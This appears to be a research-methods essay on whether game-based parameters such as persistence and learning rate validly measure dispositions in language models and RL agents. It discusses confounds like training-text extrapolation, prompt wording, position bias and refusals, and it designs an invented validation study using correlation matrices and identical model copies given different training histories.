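*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) describes two models whose training would suit this check. One data set contained 1,000 everyday situations, each with four numbered responses, and the models learned to choose withdrawn or self-blaming ones. Afterwards, the models gave more weight to negative answers on open-ended sentences and published clinical questionnaires. During training the models output only a number, but the responses they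 read described depressive behaviour in words. A told copy with the same examples in its prompt might shift in the same way.

When a copy of the model is told about a history instead of being trained on it, and its behaviour doesn't change, the result is useful evidence only if the copy can use such a description on another task. A small model may ignore the description. Even if the copy can use it, reading about a history and training on it may have different effects. Training may also strengthen a character that the model already knows from text, such as a depressed narrator. To test for this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest telling an untrained copy to play that character, or disabling the feature that represents it in the trained model.

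The audit applies the same standard to promising results in its own field, including a preprint by Schulz. Schulz paired identical small language models that took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but in each pair only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. Schulz ran no told copies, so the audit classes the result as untested against extrapolation.

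### Why famous effects make weak tests

Checking a game against established effects works less well with language models than with people. A better-known effect is more likely to be described in a model's training text, so reproducing it is weaker evidence of what the game measures.

As with games for people, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the effect would be without the process. If models with the process would show the effect 90 per cent of the time, and models without the process would show it 75 per cent of the time by extrapolating from text, a positive result multiplies the odds in favour of the process by only 1.2. If the effect is so obscure that extrapolation would produce it only 5 per cent of the time, a positive result multiplies those odds by 18.

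A figure of 75 per cent is plausible. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects in psychology and 46 to 63 per cent of interactions in large replication efforts. Some of those successes may reflect processes that GPT-4 shares with people, so the rates don't measure extrapolation alone. But GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none, as one would expect from a model that has learned how experiments usually turn out.

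A model can extrapolate to a new experiment from what it has read about similar ones, so using a study published after the model's training doesn't rule out training text as an explanation for its answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 469 effects, many of them published after its training data ended.

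However, language models don't always reproduce famous human effects. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had models imagine emotional scenes before playing the Iowa Gambling Task. Happiness speeds up people's early gains in this task and sadness makes them more gradual, but emotion had no significant effect on the models on average. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that gpt-oss-120B, an open model, showed almost no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that training text explains every human-like result, and they need a forecast for the particular effect they want to use.

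### Wording, order, refusals and familiar items

Even naming the experiment can create an effect. Bose adapted a classic conformity experiment in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the instructions described a routine group task, but did so 83 per cent of the time when told that this was a replication of the conformity experiment. In those cases it sometimes stated the right answer before giving the group's. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either description. Running the game without naming the experiment or the trait is a sensible check, because an effect that appears only when they are named is not a general disposition.

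The names of the options matter too. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), language models chose between three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. When the best option was labelled "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", OLMo 3.1 chose the worst one on almost every turn of a clothing-recommendation task. Its choices looked extremely persistent but depended on the label. With random strings as names, it lost less than half as much reward. In the same study, models explored much more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. Evaluators can check for both problems by using meaningless names and adding a constant to every reward.

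Prompts can also change how a model works through a game. In the inspection game, for example, asking for a prediction changed which cognitive model fitted best. In Hao and colleagues' card-sorting task with text descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed an average of 0.5 categories when it had to answer immediately and 5.0 when it could reason first. Its perseverative errors fell from 15.9 to 6.3. Evaluators should repeat a game with several wordings and report how much the parameters change.

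A preference for the option listed first can look like persistence. A player that ignores rewards and picks the first option 80 per cent of the time will repeat its last choice on 68 per cent of trials (0.8² + 0.2²), which corresponds to a persistence parameter of about 0.75. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was strongest when two options were close in value. This bias is therefore a particular problem for bandit trials with tied options, which are otherwise the best trials for separating persistence from uneven learning.

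Wang and colleagues saw such a bias when both planets in their bandit paid equally. The models almost always visited Planet X first and often stayed there after an early win. The prompt always named X before Y, so the bias could come from either the position or the letter. Austin and colleagues shuffled the order at the start of each run, which stops the bias from always favouring the same option, but the player in the example would still repeat 68 per cent of its choices. Shuffling the order on every trial would lower that to 50 per cent.

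Refusals can distort a comparison by removing more data from one condition than another. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups. In one version, it refused 24 per cent of the time with no assigned personality and about 2 per cent with one. Any difference in favouritism between those conditions could come from which answers are missing. Bose almost missed the refusals because the software didn't recognise their curly apostrophes and counted the refusals as unreadable answers. Evaluators should report refusals and invalid answers separately for each condition, then recalculate the results without them.

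Wang and colleagues scored invalid answers as losses, which could make a formatting error look like a response to bad luck. Milano and Marocco avoided refusals by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers. Every question then gets a score, but the score may reflect an answer the model would almost never give.

The test may also be in a model's training text. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four published questionnaires. GPT-5 filled in a missing keyword correctly for 79 per cent of the items. When asked to aim for a particular score, it missed by an average of 0.1 points per item, whereas random answers would miss by about two. This shows that models can steer their scores when asked, but it does not show that they do so without being asked.

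The usual check is to write new items or change the task's content. Hao and colleagues replaced the coloured shapes on their cards with planetary orbits, atmospheres and moons. The models did about as well as before, so they weren't relying on memorised cards. But even with new content, a model can still draw on general knowledge of how an experiment should turn out. In another of Bose's experiments, naming the effect under study made gpt-oss-120B show it even more strongly with an invented scenario than with the textbook one.

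General knowledge may be a larger problem than memory of specific papers. *CogGym* (2026) asked models to name the paper that an experiment came from. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.3 per cent of the time and open ones 0.1 per cent, and recognising the paper didn't seem to affect how closely their answers matched people's.

### What a correct forecast leaves open

A correct forecast doesn't show that the process is absent. The forecasting models also predicted that a person would feel more anxious after reading about a car accident, and that person may really be anxious. A language model that shared the human process would also behave as the literature predicts. Schulz and Scheuber's rule of discounting predictable results will therefore reject some true claims, and nobody has measured how many.

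The objection also matters little if evaluators only want to know whether an agent will keep calling a broken tool, wherever that tendency came from. But it matters if they use a famous human effect to argue that their bandit task measures persistence, because the agent may show the effect only in games that resemble the published ones.

Agents trained only by reward have read no text, so they can't have learned disorder-like behaviour from it. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026), such agents moved around small grid worlds, and changes to their rewards produced behaviour resembling seven disorders. For example, a penalty for having threats in view reduced the share of agents choosing a valuable but risky goal from 73 per cent to zero. Prasad acknowledges that such a penalty would obviously cause avoidance. The more interesting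 result is that the avoidance continued after the penalty ended, and faded only when the agents met the threats gradually, as in exposure therapy.

The agents may have learned this behaviour from the grid, though. An agent that avoids a place never finds out when the place has become safe, so its avoidance may reflect what it experienced there rather than a general tendency. Prasad reproduced the depression-like and addiction-like behaviour in a three-dimensional environment, but trained a different kind of agent there. This shows that the method works in more than one environment, but it does not show that an agent would carry its behaviour from one to another.

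## How to design a validation study for AI agents

A good validation study of a persistence parameter must be able to show that the parameter doesn't measure persistence. This section uses an invented study of persistence and learning rate, with invented results, as an example. Each step deals with a problem that has weakened real studies. The research team uses small language models because it has to train hundreds of agents. It first measures how the agents differ from one another, then gives identical agents different training to make them differ.

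### The claims and the agents

The team starts by writing down its claims and the environments they cover. The claim about persistence is that an agent with a higher persistence parameter repeats its choices more, whatever they earned. The claim about learning is that an agent with a higher learning rate changes its choices more after a single outcome. Both claims cover games and tool-use tasks with two to six options, in which the best option changes every 15 to 100 trials. Neither claim covers continuing to work on a hard problem, which would need its own evidence. The team sets this range in advance so that it can't later dismiss a failed prediction as outside the range.

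The team then trains 220 agents from one small open model, each with its own random seed and its own mix of choice games. Agents that differ only in their seeds may be nearly identical, so most of the variety has to come from the mix of games. Across the mixes, the team varies how often the better option changes independently of whether an agent loses points for switching. If games in which the better option rarely changed usually penalised switching too, persistence and slow learning would go together simply because the team had trained them together.

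### Three tasks and several rival models

Every agent does three tasks:

- a bandit task with two options, which pay one coin or nothing and sometimes swap their chances
- a tool task with four interchangeable tools, only one of which works at a time
- a route task with three ways to work, whose travel times drift from day to day

The training games resemble the bandit task. The tool and route tasks are held-out environments, so the team uses only simulated players to decide how to analyse them.

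The team fits several models to each agent's choices in each task. Some have a persistence parameter, some have unequal learning rates and some have both. Others describe players who infer when the best option has changed, prefer the first option listed or follow a fixed schedule. Before any agent plays, the team simulates choices from every model, as Ostwald and colleagues did with their candidate models, and checks that fitting recovers both the model that produced the choices and its parameter values. The team draws the simulated values from the range it expects in real agents and sets in advance the lowest acceptable correlation between simulated and recovered values, say 0.8.

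Pilot runs of the bandit task show whether the parameter estimates vary enough between agents to rank them. In Wang and colleagues' bandits with equal reward chances, the learning rate was highly reliable, but the inverse temperature had a reliability of about zero, apparently because so many estimates were at the upper limit.

For the generative check, the team simulates each agent's best model and compares the simulated behaviour with the agent's own where the rival models make different predictions, such as in choices between tied options or after an unexpectedly late reversal. If the model fails this check, the team assigns that agent no parameters. The team reports how many agents it excludes this way, because a claim that covers only a third of the agents is much narrower than one that covers them all.

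### A matrix that fails

Each agent now has six scores, one for persistence (P) and one for learning rate (L) in each of the three tasks. The team correlates them across the 220 agents. In this invented matrix, the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Bandit P | Bandit L | Tools P | Tools L | Routes P | Routes L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit P | (0.82) | | | | | |
| Bandit L | 0.61 | (0.78) | | | | |
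| Tools P | 0.21 | 0.12 | (0.80) | | | |
| Tools L | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.58 | (0.76) | | |
| Routes P | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 | (0.81) | |
| Routes L | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.63 | (0.79) |

These results are not enough to call the study a success, even though the scores are reliable and the correlations are statistically significant. Persistence scores correlate at 0.19 to 0.24 between tasks and learning rate scores at 0.16 to 0.22, and with 220 agents any correlation above about 0.13 is significant. The persistence and learning rate correlations are also higher than the average of 0.10 between scores that share neither a construct nor a task. Campbell and Fiske require this and call it so obvious that it might not need stating, though they found that published tests often failed it.

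The matrix fails when correlations across tasks are compared with correlations within a task. Scores for the same construct in different tasks correlate at 0.20 on average, while scores for different constructs in the same task correlate at 0.61. Persistence in the bandit task accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between agents in persistence with tools (0.21²), while learning rate in the bandit task accounts for 37 per cent of the differences in persistence in that same task (0.61²). The scores therefore mostly measure how an agent handles a particular task.

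Correcting for measurement error raises the two averages to about 0.25 and 0.77, which still doesn't support the trait reading. Averaging each agent's persistence over the three tasks doesn't help much either. That average would correlate at about 0.45 with average persistence on three new tasks of the same kind, but at 0.58 with the average learning rate on the original three.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format had about twice the weight of sharing a concept in predicting how closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed (0.275 against 0.138). Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, agreed better with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks.

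### A matrix that passes

The next matrix is also invented, with the same agents, tasks and reliabilities.

| | Bandit P | Bandit L | Tools P | Tools L | Routes P | Routes L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit P | (0.82) | | | | | |
| Bandit L | 0.27 | (0.78) | | | | |
| Tools P | 0.58 | 0.13 | (0.80) | | | |
| Tools L | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.22 | (0.76) | | |
| Routes P | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.09 | (0.81) | |
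| Routes L | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.25 | (0.79) |

Here the lowest correlation for the same construct in different tasks is 0.47, and the highest for different constructs in the same task is 0.27. The task still affects the scores, as it nearly always does, but the construct affects them more. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* shows how to test such comparisons formally instead of judging them by eye. Campbell and Fiske also want the constructs to correlate with one another in the same pattern under every method. Checking this requires at least three constructs, so the team would benefit from adding inverse temperature.

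General ability could still explain the agreement in persistence, so the team gives every agent a set of unrelated reasoning problems. If persistence in each task correlates at $r_a$ with ability, and persistence correlates at $r$ between tasks, the correlation with ability held constant is

$$\frac{r - r_a^2}{1 - r_a^2}$$

The three measures of persistence have an average correlation $r$ of 0.58. If each measure's correlation with ability, $r_a$, is 0.5, the average correlation is still 0.44 after controlling for ability. If $r_a$ is 0.75, it falls to 0.04, which means the measures correlate almost entirely because they all reflect ability.

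The closest real example is *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), which scored six personality facets of simulated users by three methods. In 360 tests, 99 per cent of the correlations between methods scoring the same facet were significantly above zero, and 71 per cent exceeded the correlations between different facets scored by the same method. Overall, 68 per cent met both these requirements and the easier comparison. But the simulated users differed because researchers had given them different personas, so the result shows only that the methods agree about an assigned persona. They could agree even if there were no lasting differences between models.

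### Predicting behaviour at work

A parameter could pass all of these checks and still not predict behaviour outside short tasks. The team gives the agents a longer job, such as cleaning up a set of damaged files over 300 steps, with tools that sometimes stop working. The team measures how often an agent calls a tool that has already failed three times in a row. Before the agents start, the team publishes its prediction that persistence in the three short tasks will forecast this number.

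The forecast has to be more accurate than two simpler ones, one based on general ability and the other on the plain switch rate. With 220 agents, the team has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.19. A weaker correlation could easily go unnoticed, but it would explain less than 4 per cent of the differences in behaviour.

The team also records how long each agent keeps working on a file that is difficult but possible to repair. The original claim does not cover this behaviour. If the parameter predicts it anyway, the team would have reason to test a broader claim on new agents.

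Researchers can count failed calls without a judge, but they would need one to rate how stubborn an agent seemed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard for behaviour because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate.

Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, such as autonomous replication. Persistence can be tested harmlessly by giving an agent broken tools, so it is a good property for checking whether game scores predict behaviour on work tasks.

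### Assigning histories to identical copies

So far the team could have done the same with people, at greater expense. But it can also copy its subjects. It makes four copies of each of the 220 agents and randomly assigns them to four training histories of equal length:

| | Better option changes rarely | Better option changes often |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one's choice is free | Neither construct raised | Learning rate raised |
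| Changing one's choice costs 0.1 points | Persistence raised | Both raised |

The cost suits persistence particularly well. Consider a player who uses the logistic choice rule and thinks only about the next choice. If switching costs $c$, the log-odds of repeating the last choice become

$$\beta\big[Q_{\text{last}} - (Q_{\text{other}} - c)\big] = \beta(Q_{\text{last}} - Q_{\text{other}}) + \beta c$$

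The cost therefore has exactly the same effect as a persistence parameter of $\beta c$ (0.5 when $\beta$ is 5 and $c$ is 0.1) and does not change the learning rule. Before testing, the team removes the cost and says so in the instructions. A copy should then repeat its choices less if it was only responding to the cost, but keep repeating them if training has instilled a habit.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) calls a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A passing correlation matrix doesn't establish the causal part. If some agents tend to copy the last answer in their prompt, for example, that alone could make "persistence" scores agree across all three tasks. Randomly assigning histories to copies of an agent comes closer to meeting this definition than any correlation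 does. The copies then differ systematically only in their histories, so a reliable difference in their scores must come from those histories.

That still doesn't prove that persistence causes the scores, because the team controls the history and not the attribute. Most of the evidence comes from the selective pattern of effects. If the cost raises persistence in every task without changing the learning rate, and frequent changes raise the learning rate in every task without changing persistence, a rival explanation has to account for both effects.

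Borsboom and colleagues go further and argue that validation should study the process linking attribute to score, rather than correlations with other attributes. That seems too strict for a team deciding whether to drop a claim. The failing matrix is a good reason to stop calling the bandit score a measure of persistence, even if nobody knows what process produced the score.

Showing that a history does not change a construct takes more agents than showing that it does. About 34 agents are enough to detect a rise of 0.5 standard deviations of the differences between copies. Showing that the learning rate has moved by less than 0.2 of these standard deviations takes about 214, so the team trained 220. A non-significant difference in a small sample would not be enough to show that the learning rate had stayed within that limit.

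### Does training teach the test?

The obvious objection is that agents learn from the cost how to behave in choice games, so their scores in those games could rise afterwards without any change in what the games are meant to measure.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest several controls for training effects of this kind. One is to train other copies for the same number of steps without the feature of interest. The four histories already include this control. Another is to check that unrelated abilities are intact, since general damage to a model can look like a change in one disposition. They also recommend a test outside the training conditions. A copy that is only told about the cost would show whether describing it has the same effect as training with it.

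The held-out tasks should also distinguish an agent that repeats its choice from one that repeats its reply. In the training games, each option always has the same letter, so the two behaviours look the same. In the tool task, the team can shuffle the letters before every step, so that calling the same tool again usually means giving a different letter. An agent that has learned to repeat letters will then no longer look persistent. A harder version of the task moves the agent to another tool automatically unless it asks to stay.

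If training makes an agent repeat its choices in unfamiliar tasks, under different names and when repeating takes extra effort, it has raised the agent's persistence in the ordinary sense of the word. That largely answers the objection that the training only taught the test. The objection holds if the effect appears only in the bandit task.

### An experiment that used matched copies

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, gave identical copies of a model different histories to test whether control over rewards makes a model learn faster later. In the first of two experiments, one copy of a small language model answered A or B twice and usually earned a reward for one particular sequence. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Schulz then kept only the models' weights and trained both copies on a new task.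 The copy that had controlled its rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points.

But control had also changed what the copies practised. Those with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while their twins gave it in 634. To measure the effect of practice, Schulz trained other copies on the same answers without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than copies with no reward training, compared with 3.81 points for copies with control. Practice could therefore explain nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

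The second experiment, described in Schulz and Scheuber's audit, removed this difference by training both twins on the same fixed answers. The twin whose rewards followed a rule still learned faster, by an average of 8.7 points, so practice at particular answers can't explain the gap. Schulz raises another possibility, which the experiment doesn't rule out, that rewards that follow a rule push the model in a consistent direction and any consistent push might be enough to speed up learning.

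Schulz also looked for the process behind the effect, as Borsboom and colleagues recommend. From each copy's weights in the first experiment, Schulz built a simple approximation of how its answers would change during training. The approximation predicted advantages of 3.1 to 5.4 points on the four versions of the new task, and the actual advantages were 3.3 to 5.4. When Schulz gave both copies the original model's response to training but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage almost vanished. The advantage therefore seems to come from how the weights respond to training rather than from how the copies answered beforehand.

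Schulz's study is a strong demonstration of the method, but it doesn't validate a learning rate. It measured how fast further training changes a model, not how outcomes change the model's choices during a game. It also didn't include a second construct that control shouldn't affect. All 16 pairs in the second experiment came from one starting model, though the first experiment's result replicated with eight other starting models and a larger model. Fitting learning rates and persistence to both twins' play in unfamiliar bandit tasks would turn the design into a validation study.

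### Measuring how the learning rate changes

The matrices above use the level of an agent's learning rate, but an adaptive disposition shows in how much the agent adjusts that rate when conditions change. The team therefore makes rewards change faster, which should raise the rate, and adds noise, which should lower it. The route task suits this well because the team can set the drift and the noise in travel times separately.

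Three hypothetical agents show why both matter. One always uses the best fixed learning rate for the game, another never adjusts, and the third mistakes noise for change.

| Version of the game | Adapts | Never adjusts | Mistakes noise for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, little noise | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Fast change, little noise | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Slow change, much noise | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
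| Fast change, much noise | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| **Average response to change** | 0.26 | 0 | 0.28 |
| **Average response to noise** | −0.26 | 0 | 0.16 |

In the first version, all three agents look the same. Speeding up the changes separates the agent that never adjusts from the other two, which still match until the team adds noise. The two averages at the bottom replace the learning rate as scores in the matrix. They require four versions of each task, which is tedious for people but easy for AI agents.

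*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) used such a design with 2,532 people, who tried to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when wind scattered the bags. But 349 of them clearly learned faster in response to noise, and 315 learned more slowly in response to change. Fang and Piray also point out that someone whose learning rate is already close to 1 can't raise it much further, so a study that varies only the speed of change may wrongly make this person look insensitive to it. Noisy versions of the task lower the rate, which leaves room for it to rise.

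Change scores have given mixed results in humans. In Pulcu and Browning (2025), *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, 70 people learned faster when outcomes changed faster but didn't respond consistently to noise, whereas an ideal learner given the same outcomes adjusted to both. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* found higher learning rates in the stable environment, the opposite of what its researchers had predicted. Change scores can also be as unreliable as the Horizon task's were, so the team has to repeat all four versions and check that the agents rank in the same order each time.

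*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) is an early precedent in AI. The researchers trained a recurrent network on bandits whose reward probabilities changed slowly in some games and quickly in others. With the weights frozen, the network's fitted learning rate was higher in the fast games. As a control, the researchers fitted the same models to a simulated player with a fixed learning rate of 0.5 and correctly found no change, so the fitting hadn't created the effect. However, the network had been trained at both speeds, and the study didn't vary noise separately.

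The team tests whether such adaptation is general by using speeds of change and noise levels outside the training range. It can also add two histories, one in which all the games change at the same speed and one in which the speed varies around the same average. The varied history should increase the response to change without affecting persistence. The team should choose the range carefully, because *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) shows that in some sets of bandit games the best strategy is not to learn during the game.

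### Results that would defeat each claim

The team publishes the following table before it collects any data.

| Claim | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Persistence is a general tendency in these agents | It correlates more strongly with learning scores in the same task than with persistence in other tasks |
| Persistence is more than general ability | Its agreement between tasks disappears when ability is held constant |
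| Training with a switching cost raises persistence | Copies trained with the cost score no higher in the held-out tasks, or only when the letters stay in place |
| Persistence and learning are separate | The cost shifts the learning scores by more than 0.2 standard deviations, or the varied history shifts persistence by that much |
| An agent adapts how fast it learns | Outside its training range, its learning rate doesn't rise with faster change or doesn't fall with more noise |
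| Persistence scores predict behaviour at work | They add nothing to ability and switch rate in forecasting calls to broken tools |

A claim that fails the study may still hold in a narrower form. If measures of persistence agree between the bandit and route tasks but not with the tool task, persistence may be a tendency that appears only when outcomes are numbers. The team would have to test this narrower claim on new agents, because it came up with the claim after seeing the results.

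Some results would be inconclusive. If persistence in one task correlated at 0.35 with persistence in another and at 0.40 with learning rate in the same task, 220 agents would be too few to tell which correlation was really higher. The team would have to train more agents or leave the claim undecided.
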